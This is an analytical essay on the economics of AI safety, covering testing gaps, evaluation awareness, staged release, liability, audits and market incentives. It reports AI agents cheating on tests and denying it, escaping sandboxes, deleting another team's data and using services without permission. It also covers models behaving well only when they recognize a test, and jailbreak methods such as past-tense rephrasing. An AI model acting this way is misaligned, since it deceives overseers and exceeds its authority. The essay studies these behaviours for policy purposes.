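A real test finds some kinds of flaw and misses others. Suppose that half of all serious flaws are hidden from the test, and that each month of testing finds a quarter of the remaining visible ones. With $1 trillion at stake, a developer that bears all the harm should test for 12 months. By then the risk from visible flaws has fallen from 1% to 0.03%, but the risk from hidden flaws is still 1%. Expected harm at launch is $10.3 billion, and further testing could remove only about $0.3 billion of it. With a test that could find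 every kind of flaw, the developer would test for 14 months and leave less than $0.4 billion of expected harm.

A high φ still matters when existing tests can find no more flaws. A developer that faces $10.3 billion of expected harm will not launch a system worth less than that. It would also pay up to $5 billion for a new test that found half of the hidden flaws. A developer with only $2.5 billion to lose would pay at most $12.5 million for the same test. Limits on what developers can pay may therefore keep tests from improving, because these limits make better tests less valuable to the companies best placed to invent them.

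### Qualities that buyers cannot judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before a purchase from those they discover only through use. Shoppers can see the color of a coat, but they have to try a canned soup to learn how it tastes. Economists call products like the soup *experience goods*. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added qualities that buyers may never learn. A patient whose appendix was removed usually cannot tell whether she needed the operation. Economists call products and services whose quality stays uncertain even after use *credence goods*.

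The difference is in d, the term in the Klein–Leffler condition for the chance that buyers detect bad quality. In the earlier $90 example, the firm stays honest only if d is at least 20%. For an AI system's ordinary mistakes, d is well above 20%, because a business that uses the system every day soon notices them.

If a flaw is disastrous but rarely causes harm, d is very low, even if everyone would notice the disaster and know who caused it, because most years pass without one. Suppose an unsafe model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a safe one has none. Customers who at first thought their model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe would, after ten years without a disaster, still put the chance that it was unsafe at 47%. With d at 1%, the price in the example would have to rise from $90 to $280 to keep the firm honest.

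An independent tester can tell buyers before the purchase what they could not learn for themselves, as crash testers do for cars. How much this helps depends on how good the tests are.

### What tests before release miss

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Many tests use multiple-choice questions that a model can answer through shortcuts, and some harms appear only when people use the model. In one study, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

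No list of tests can cover everything millions of users might try. Researchers got around some models' safeguards by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. *Red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is more flexible than a fixed test, but its results depend on who the testers are, how many attempts they make and how much access the developer gives them. Bengio and colleagues stress that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

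Testing does find serious problems, as OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows. The evidence therefore fits the example in which some flaws are visible and others hidden. Nobody knows how large the hidden share is, and it may be growing, because models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

### Models that recognize a test

A weak brake cable is just as weak during an inspection as it is in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, however, had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while the tests lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. An AI model may also behave differently in a test, even though nobody programmed it to.

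*EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On some sets of test transcripts, three leading models gave an average probability of more than 83% that the transcripts came from tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that larger open-weight models recognize tests better than smaller ones, so models may get better at recognizing tests as they improve.

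Models can also notice a test while working on a task, which is harder than judging a transcript. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's description of how it tested the model. In one alignment evaluation, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts. It may have recognized other tests without saying so.

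Models' ability to recognize tests matters only if it changes their behavior, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments on models secretly working against their instructions. The models did this less often when their reasoning mentioned a test, and could do it more often when researchers removed that reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert behavior but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognizing the tests.

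Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency, and that a test exposes the tendency in 90% of the models that have it. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 1.1%. Now suppose that dangerous models recognize the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do. The test then exposes only 18% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to 8.4%. Repeating the test adds little, because a model that recognized it once will probably recognize it again. This violates the testing model's assumption that each additional month finds the same fraction of the remaining defects.

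*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. Declining was right if the results could not support a conclusion, but it left buyers and regulators without an independent opinion.

None of this shows that models that recognize tests are dangerous, since they may behave equally well outside them. In one study, researchers reduced the problem by altering a model's internal signals to make it less aware of the test, and its answers moved closer to those it gives in real use. More realistic tests would also help. Monitoring models after release, like measuring Volkswagen's cars on the road, would help too, but it finds a flaw only after the public has been exposed to it.

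### Harm that nobody can undo

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes three ways to limit the harm an AI agent does: catching harmful actions through review, reversing them, and preventing them by removing the agent's power to take them. It argues that review and reversal cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. A bank can often recover a mistaken payment, but no later correction can undo the damage done when an agent publishes a patient's medical records.

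Some releases also can't be undone. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can download and run the model. Bengio and colleagues explain that the developer can't recall those copies or make users install an update. Websites can take the model down, which hinders casual misuse, but determined users can keep and share their copies and retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

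Publishing the weights can make defects harder to repair but easier to find, since many more researchers can look for them. That tradeoff is good for ordinary bugs but bad when the model can help someone build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A closed model's developer may therefore have only months to learn about a dangerous ability before others can download a model that has it.

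### The case for learning through use

If tests miss many of an AI system's flaws, people may have to discover them by using it. A laboratory can study the direct effects of an AI tutor, for example, but not how students and teachers will change their habits over several years. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that the need to learn from use can justify faster adoption.

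His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ (mu), AI also does damage h, which is larger than b. Wider adoption in the first period makes it more likely that society will discover the damage in time for the second. If society can then give AI up, full adoption at the start is worth

b − μh + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ (delta) is the weight society gives to the second period. The last term is the benefit from continuing if AI turns out to be harmless.

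If b = 1, h = 4 and δ = 0.9, the payoffs in the paper imply these levels of adoption in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Use teaches nothing | Society can later give AI up | Society cannot give up AI it has adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 27% | None | Full | 45% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |

If society can stop using a technology after adopting it, the chance to learn justifies trying even one that seems likely to do more harm than good. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic society should hold back a little, while a moderately pessimistic one should still try AI in part of the economy.

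But giving up AI in this model prevents damage only in the second period, and society still suffers the damage from the first. If the damage were 100 times the benefit, learning would raise the highest acceptable chance of harm only from 1% to 1.9%. Gans mainly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity problems, and his argument is much stronger for these than for a catastrophe.

Developers make a similar case for releasing models gradually. Tan notes that Sam Altman has often defended OpenAI's releases as a way to "iteratively deploy" AI and let society get used to it. The argument supports small releases better than large ones. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. He also describes *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), in which regulators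 can learn from testing without any real adoption.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about businesses that adopt AI. They can learn a great deal from a well-designed pilot without full-scale use, and deploying early doesn't guarantee that they will learn anything useful. A developer that cites learning as its reason for a release should be able to say what it expects to learn and why a smaller release would not be enough.

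### The case for waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches the opposite recommendation because it makes a different assumption about learning. In the model, society gradually discovers whether a new technology is dangerous even if few industries use it. If it is dangerous, some of the industries that have adopted it cannot switch back. Waiting therefore lets society learn more about the danger before industries adopt a technology they may be unable to abandon.

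In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology then cannot abandon it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to 8.4%. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

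In the model, a more promising technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Its benefits grow so quickly that a few years' delay reduces them relatively little in the long run, while the losses from being unable to switch back keep growing. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they count only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk industries choose freely while keeping the technology out of high-risk ones for longer.

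The long delays depend on the assumption that society can learn about the danger over time without using the technology. If the danger could be discovered only through use, society would learn nothing from waiting 40 years. Acemoglu and Lensman made the assumption mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes both kinds of learning. A company can expand its technology but never shrink it, and it may care less than society about the harm. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. A company that stays below the limit probably knows of a reason for caution, and society benefits from that caution too. The limit therefore works even when the company knows more than the regulator.

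Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. Among the rules that match it, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would always still want to enforce later. They also note that going slowly gives researchers time to develop protections, which strengthens the case for a limit.

### Whether small failures come first

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a technology used on a very small scale does very little harm. Much of the disagreement about learning through use depends on whether that is true of AI, and on whether small failures have the same causes as large ones.

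The system described earlier has a 2% chance of a flaw that would do $1 trillion of harm, so releasing it to everyone at once means $20 billion of expected harm. The developer could instead release it to 1% of users first, watch for problems and repair any flaw it discovers.

| What the flaw does in the limited release | Expected harm, counting both releases |
|---|---|
| Appears 90% of the time and does 1% of the full harm | $2.2 billion |
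| Appears 90% of the time and does the full harm at once | $20 billion |
| Never appears until everyone has access | $20 billion |

The limited release removes almost nine-tenths of the expected harm in the first row and none in the others. It also fails if it reveals many small problems unrelated to the dangerous flaw. It may then make matters worse, because engineers who have fixed those problems may feel safer than they should.

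A limited release catches only some kinds of AI failure before they do great harm. An unreliable medical chatbot harms its users one at a time, so a limited release would reveal the problem after harming only a few people. If a model can help build a biological weapon, one of its first thousand users might be enough to cause a disaster. A flaw that arises only when millions of AI agents deal with one another would not appear in a small release.

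The 2026 break-ins during security tests are encouraging in that they did limited damage while revealing that models can be reckless in pursuing a task, a tendency that could do far more harm in a stronger model. Developers can learn from such incidents if they look for the underlying cause. But a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test might also behave well in a closely watched trial, which would then fail to reveal the defect.

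### Whether a warning disaster would slow the race

Some people expect a serious but survivable AI accident to frighten companies and governments into being careful. Tan's examples of possible warnings are a trading program that sets off a financial crash, a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid, and criminals who use AI to make a new pathogen.

He doubts that such a disaster alone would slow a race, because his threshold for deploying first doesn't depend on how bad a catastrophe would be.

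The threshold does depend on the estimated chance that the system is safe, however, and an accident would probably change that estimate too. In Tan's race with a $10 billion deployment cost, a fall in that chance from 90% to 50% raises the threshold from $11.1 billion to $20 billion. That increase is small compared with the threshold for the two rivals together. If a catastrophe would cost each of them $1 trillion, deployment would not make sense for them jointly until the system was worth about $2 trillion.

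A more serious weakness is that Tan's game ends when somebody deploys. A warning disaster would normally come from an earlier, weaker system, and developers would still have decisions to make afterward, which Tan's model leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, two firms race permanently if they believe the hazard rate is 0.4% a month, but not if they believe it is 1.2%, so an accident that persuaded them of the higher figure would end the permanent race.

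Tan also accepts that a warning would work if it led governments to impose liability or make rivals share the prize. This is a large exception, because one of the main ways disasters have made industries safer is by prompting new laws, as the American drug deaths of 1937 did.

Still, a government that waits for a warning is relying on the first major accident to be survivable and to lead to the right law. The 2026 incidents are a discouraging example so far, because the White House accord that followed them does not limit speed.

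### Approval and audits before release

A government can act before any disaster by requiring approval before release, as it does for drugs. But more testing can't reveal flaws that the tests can't find. In the example with hidden flaws, a law requiring 12 months of testing would still leave $10.3 billion of expected harm.

An approval rule can do more if it specifies what happens when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose a regulator approves a model only if the chance of a dangerous tendency is below 2%. The model that passed the good test, with a 1.1% chance, may go on sale, but not the one that passed a test it could probably recognize, with an 8.4% chance. The second model's developer then has a commercial reason to invent a better test, even if it would never have to pay for a disaster.

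Developers have sometimes followed this principle voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons.

A strict rule would also keep many useful products off the market, since nearly 92% of models with an 8.4% chance of being dangerous are harmless. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers cannot yet give reliable numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behavior, so a 2% limit on every kind of risk might amount to a ban. It makes more sense to require the strictest proof only for abilities that could cause irreversible harm, and to allow limited releases where early failures are likely to be small.

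Liability would still be useful alongside such a rule, but perhaps it should not cover the full harm. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, finds that a software company liable for all damages invests too little in preventing attacks and too much in limiting the damage afterwards. Combining a minimum standard with partial liability can correct both problems. This is an exception to result 5, and it matters most when the damage is hard to limit after a successful attack.

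Audits are easier to introduce than approval. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with enough access can discover that a company has skipped its own tests, ignored a bad result or described its precautions inaccurately, even when the auditor can't find the flaws in the model.

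However, a yearly audit may not coincide with a release. If releases are spread evenly over the year, the latest audit will be six months old on average when a new model appears. At the pace AI agents are improving, the auditor may have examined a much weaker system. An audit also doesn't stop a release unless the law requires it to.

The timing of approval matters for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies use models internally that are more capable than those they sell. A rule that applies only at sale would miss any harm these models do before then, so developers would need approval before giving a powerful model internet access, even for a test.

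## Whether the demand for reliable AI also reduces the risk of catastrophe

Customers can pay for work that helps prevent a catastrophe even if they only want a reliable product. A company that lets an AI agent handle its payments wants the agent to follow instructions, report truthfully what it did and stay within its task. An agent that does these things would also be less likely to escape its developer's control, because escaping usually means deceiving somebody or exceeding its authority. If the same work makes agents more reliable and reduces the risk of catastrophe, developers may do much more of it than a low φ would suggest.

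### Safety as a selling point

A carmaker that builds reliable brakes to please drivers also protects pedestrians, even if pedestrians could never sue. Customer demand protects outsiders in this way whenever the flaw that would hurt them also bothers customers.

AI seems to have flaws of this kind. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report, which no employer would want an agent to do.

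The same disregard for limits can harm third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat. Faisal also reports that in Anthropic's research, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A developer that trains its agents not to cheat because customers dislike it may therefore also prevent much worse behavior.

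The storage test came from Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models and publishes the results. Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that developers will start competing on safety as well as ability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The argument that demand for reliable AI reduces the risk of catastrophe is stronger for accidents than for misuse. Criminals also want an agent that follows instructions and finishes the job, so if a developer perfected only its agent's obedience, the agent would be as useful to them as to anyone else.

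### What customers can see

An agent that cheats successfully looks like one that did the work. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and some read the answers from files in the testing system. Cheating raised individual models' scores by up to five times. A buyer who chose a model by its score could easily have paid extra for one that scored higher because it cheated.

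Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it. In Klein and Leffler's condition, d, the chance that buyers detect bad quality, is therefore lower for cheating than for ordinary mistakes.

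Better reliability can also increase the danger by leading customers to rely on AI more. If cheating falls from 4% of tasks to 1%, but customers respond by delegating ten times as many tasks, the number of tasks with cheating rises to two and a half times what it was. Customers who would never give an unreliable system access to bank accounts or power stations may also give that access to one they trust.

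### A model with two kinds of work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out, so a bigger bonus can make the teaching worse. They showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a flat salary.

An AI developer faces a similar choice between two kinds of work. Let v be its work on visible reliability, which earns b per unit from customers. Let s be its work on preventing catastrophes, which earns it only a small private value k per unit, perhaps through a lower risk of ruin or a clearer conscience. The cost of both together is

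½v² + ½s² + γvs.

The last term, where γ (gamma) lies between −1 and 1, shows how one kind of work affects the cost of the other. If γ is negative, each lowers the other's cost, as when the same training stops both small lies and dangerous ones. If γ is positive, each raises the other's cost, as when both need the same engineers or when making an agent more persistent makes it harder to control.

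Another unit of v earns b and costs v + γs. Another unit of s earns k and costs s + γv. The developer stops where each kind of work earns what it costs, so

b = v + γs and k = s + γv.

Substituting v = b − γs into the second equation gives

s = (k − γb)/(1 − γ²),

or zero if that is negative. The table uses k = 0.2.

| γ | Visible reliability when b = 1 | Catastrophe prevention when b = 1 | Catastrophe prevention when b = 2 |
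|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.47 | 0.93 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

A stronger market reward increases catastrophe prevention only if γ is negative. If γ is zero, the reward has no effect on prevention. If γ is positive, the reward draws effort away from prevention, which stops completely once γ reaches k/b. This happens at γ = 0.2 when b = 1, and at γ = 0.1 when b = 2. People who expect the market to prevent catastrophes are therefore right only if the two kinds of work support each other. Even a mild conflict between them is enough to make their opponents right, provided that customers pay much more for reliability than the developer gains from prevention.

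Even in the favorable case, the developer supplies less prevention than society wants. Suppose society values visible reliability as much as customers do, but a unit of prevention is worth 2 to society and only 0.2 to the developer. At γ = −0.5 and b = 1, society wants 3.33 units of prevention and the developer supplies 0.93. If b doubles, society wants 4.00 and the developer supplies 1.60. Customers have paid for a real improvement, but the gap is still 2.4 units because it depends on the difference between what prevention is worth to society and to the developer, not on b.

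Liability or a tax on risk can close the gap by raising k, but a small penalty may fail in the market that most needs one. At γ = 0.5, the developer does no prevention until k exceeds 0.5, so raising k from 0.2 to 0.4 has no effect.

### Whether the two kinds of work support each other

Anthropic's finding about cheating is the best evidence here that γ is negative. It shows that a bad habit can spread from small matters to serious ones. But a developer would be relying on the further claim that removing the small habit removes the serious one, which the finding does not show.

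How a developer reduces cheating also matters, because training can lower a model's measured rate of cheating by teaching it not to cheat or, unintentionally, by teaching it not to get caught. Teaching it not to get caught would please customers but make a disaster more likely. Kouremetis found a hint that cheating can shift to other forms when it is discouraged. Telling models not to cheat, with increasingly severe warnings, cut their propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more under stricter instructions. This result is only suggestive because the models were given instructions rather than training.

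GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026, provides some evidence for a positive γ. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". Customers want an agent to finish the job and respect limits, and they can see whether it does. If one of these visible qualities can improve while the other remains inadequate, a developer cannot assume that such improvements will also prevent catastrophe.

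Comparisons between models are mixed. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the later GPT-6.2 Astra does better than Google's Gemini 4 Neon on three quite different measures.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent cheated | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Attempts that broke safeguards against chemical weapons | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Attempts that broke safeguards against biological weapons | 2.9% | 6.2% |

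The models rank differently on resistance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA reports that two other Gemini 4 models did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. A model's performance on one kind of safety therefore doesn't reliably predict its performance on another.

A company that does well on everything doesn't show that γ is negative either, because it may spend more on everything. With γ at 0.1, a developer whose k rises from 0.2 to 0.5 does four times as much prevention and almost the same amount of work on visible reliability. A better test would be to hold the budget fixed, train otherwise identical models for different amounts of everyday reliability, and compare their behavior in rare, dangerous situations.

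The weapons safeguards do suggest that k is above zero. Very few customers pay for an AI system because it refuses to help build a chemical weapon, yet developers spend money on refusals, so law, reputation or conscience must be part of the reason. The safeguards are also much weaker against a determined attacker than these percentages suggest. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who tried fifty times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

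### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, to build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model hid the truth about what it had and had not done, and used outside services without permission. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it did not check back for further directions.

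Customer demand alone could explain the decision. A business that hands work to an agent needs an honest account of what the agent did, and these failures would have made the product worse to use. If so, the case shows that a company will give up a release date to protect ordinary product quality.

But other explanations fit just as well. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, so conscience may have played a part. The attack on Hugging Face and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal had also damaged the company's reputation. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies faced new pressure over how people could abuse their models. OpenAI could have had all of these motives, and we can't tell from the decision how much each one mattered.

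The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell while it waited. In the model by Cohen and his co-authors, a firm whose existing product earns good margins should take longer over the next one. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by November 17, at most seven weeks after the earliest date in the original plan. A company would find it much harder to hold back its only product, or one that would decide a race.

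Jain told reporters that development had to be safe inside the company too, but that OpenAI had "an extremely high bar" for what it shipped to users. A stricter standard for customers makes sense for avoiding bad products but less for preventing an escape, because a model can escape before anyone buys it. According to the Milwaukee Sun, OpenAI had earlier warned that GPT-6 Astra could at times evade human oversight, yet the model still went on sale. The two decisions are consistent with OpenAI caring more about honest progress reports than about oversight, but we cannot conclude that it does without knowing how serious each problem was.

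An earlier decision is better evidence of a motive other than sales. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that in August OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. No customer had used that model, so none could have been dissatisfied with it. OpenAI might still have feared for its reputation or expected the government to intervene. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's own claim that pausing training and testing hurt it competitively. If so, at least some safety work took resources from work that customers would have paid for, which is what a positive γ means within a company.

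### Whether buyers punish cheating

Gray Swan's tests show how much cheating customers had tolerated from AI agents by December 2026. The company ran each of 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
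| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The scenarios presumably give the agent an opportunity to cheat, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work. The estimates are also rough (Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

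Models with very different cheating rates were for sale at the same time, which would be surprising if buyers reliably punished cheating. A high rate did not keep a model off the market, but customers may still have cared about it. They may not have known the rates, since Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1 and most earlier information about safety came from the developers themselves. They may also have chosen a model with a high rate because it was fast or cheap, and used it only for tasks that left little room for cheating.

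The drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 is more encouraging. Anthropic did this before either figure was available in the tracker. Customers' complaints or the company's own researchers may have prompted the improvement, or it may have come from a better training method that would have been developed anyway.

Researchers could use the tracker to test whether customers care. If they do, models with high rates should lose sales or need price cuts, compared with equally capable models with low rates. A fall in sales alone would not show this, because newer models replace older ones every few months. Researchers would also have to separate large businesses, which can run their own tests, from people who use whatever model comes with their software.

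Publishing the rates should raise d, which strengthens the incentive to reduce cheating. It also gives developers a reason to optimize for the test itself. Gray Swan reduces this risk by keeping its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. None of this implies that the figures are wrong, but buyers who rely on them would benefit from a second tester with no such connections.

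A low failure rate in 25 scenarios is good news for someone choosing an office assistant. It is much weaker evidence against a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous action, because a test this small would probably not reveal it.

### What a share price can show

Investors could punish a dangerous developer even if customers did not. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI and a colleague put the risk of human extinction above 10%, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) humorously imagined the risks that AI companies might have to disclose before selling shares.

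In its October filing, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of catastrophic and existential risks. Anyone who read the filing before buying shares knew that the company considered such a disaster possible.

Strong demand for shares in such a company would not prove that investors ignored the danger, because the danger may already have lowered the offer price. Later price changes would be hard to attribute to safety if other news about the company came out at the same time, a problem Bromiley and Marcus found with car recalls.

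Share prices would be a poor measure of catastrophic risk even if every investor were perfectly informed. Suppose a share would be worth $100 without a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 10%. If the disaster would ruin only this company, investors will pay about $90, and the company gains by becoming safer. If it would destroy everything, then houses, cash and every other company's shares lose the same 10% of their expected worth. An investor has nowhere safer to put the money, so the share still trades for $100. The shared loss doesn't affect the choice between assets, much as it doesn't affect the choice to deploy first in Tan's race.

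If the economy survives a disaster, investors can escape the damage by buying something else. But large funds that own shares in thousands of companies would also lose on their other holdings if an AI developer caused a financial crash. These funds have a reason to want developers to be careful. They would have to act by voting or pressing managers, because selling the developer's shares would not protect the other companies they own. How much they can achieve depends on how many votes their shares carry.

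### When a weak safety rule backfires

Many customers buy a medical or legal product from a specialist that has adapted a general model, and never deal with the company that trained the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that regulating the specialist can make the product less safe than having no rule at all, even though the specialist knows how people will use it.

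In the model, the general developer moves first and chooses how much to invest in performance and in safety. The specialist then builds on both. The finished product earns more if it performs better or is safer, and the two firms split the revenue in fixed proportions. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both firms, with strict penalties for missing it.

A small example involving only safety shows how a rule can backfire. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 1, which the two firms share equally. Doing x units of safety work costs either firm ½x².

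| Rule | Developer's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Developer must reach 1, finished product 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without a rule, each firm stops at 0.5, because it receives only half of what its work earns. In the second row, the developer knows that the specialist must deliver 0.8 regardless. It can do nothing and still collect half the revenue, so total safety falls by a fifth. A required level of 0.75 or less would change nothing here, and one above 1 would raise total safety as long as the specialist stayed in business. Total safety falls when the required level is between 0.75 and 1, slightly below what the market already provides.

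A strong enough rule on both firms makes the product safer and both firms richer. Each can invest more because it knows the other will not take advantage. Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire if costs are quadratic, as they are here, and if both firms would do some work on performance and safety without regulation. This holds even when safety work makes performance more expensive, up to a limit. A rule that binds only the general developer never backfires in their model.

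The result depends on buyers paying for safety, so it applies mainly to reliability that buyers can see. If a kind of safety earns no revenue, firms do none of it without a rule, so a weak rule has nothing to reduce. The danger to catastrophe prevention is indirect. If γ is negative, a developer that cuts back on everyday safety because the specialist must supply it will also do less to prevent a catastrophe.

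The model also assumes that the specialist can make up whatever the developer leaves out. That is realistic for checking medical advice, but much less so for a tendency to deceive, which a small software company could hardly find in someone else's AI model, let alone remove. The specialist may even undo some of the developer's work, since Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. A rule meant to prevent catastrophes should therefore apply to the company that trains the AI model and set a standard above what its customers already pay for.
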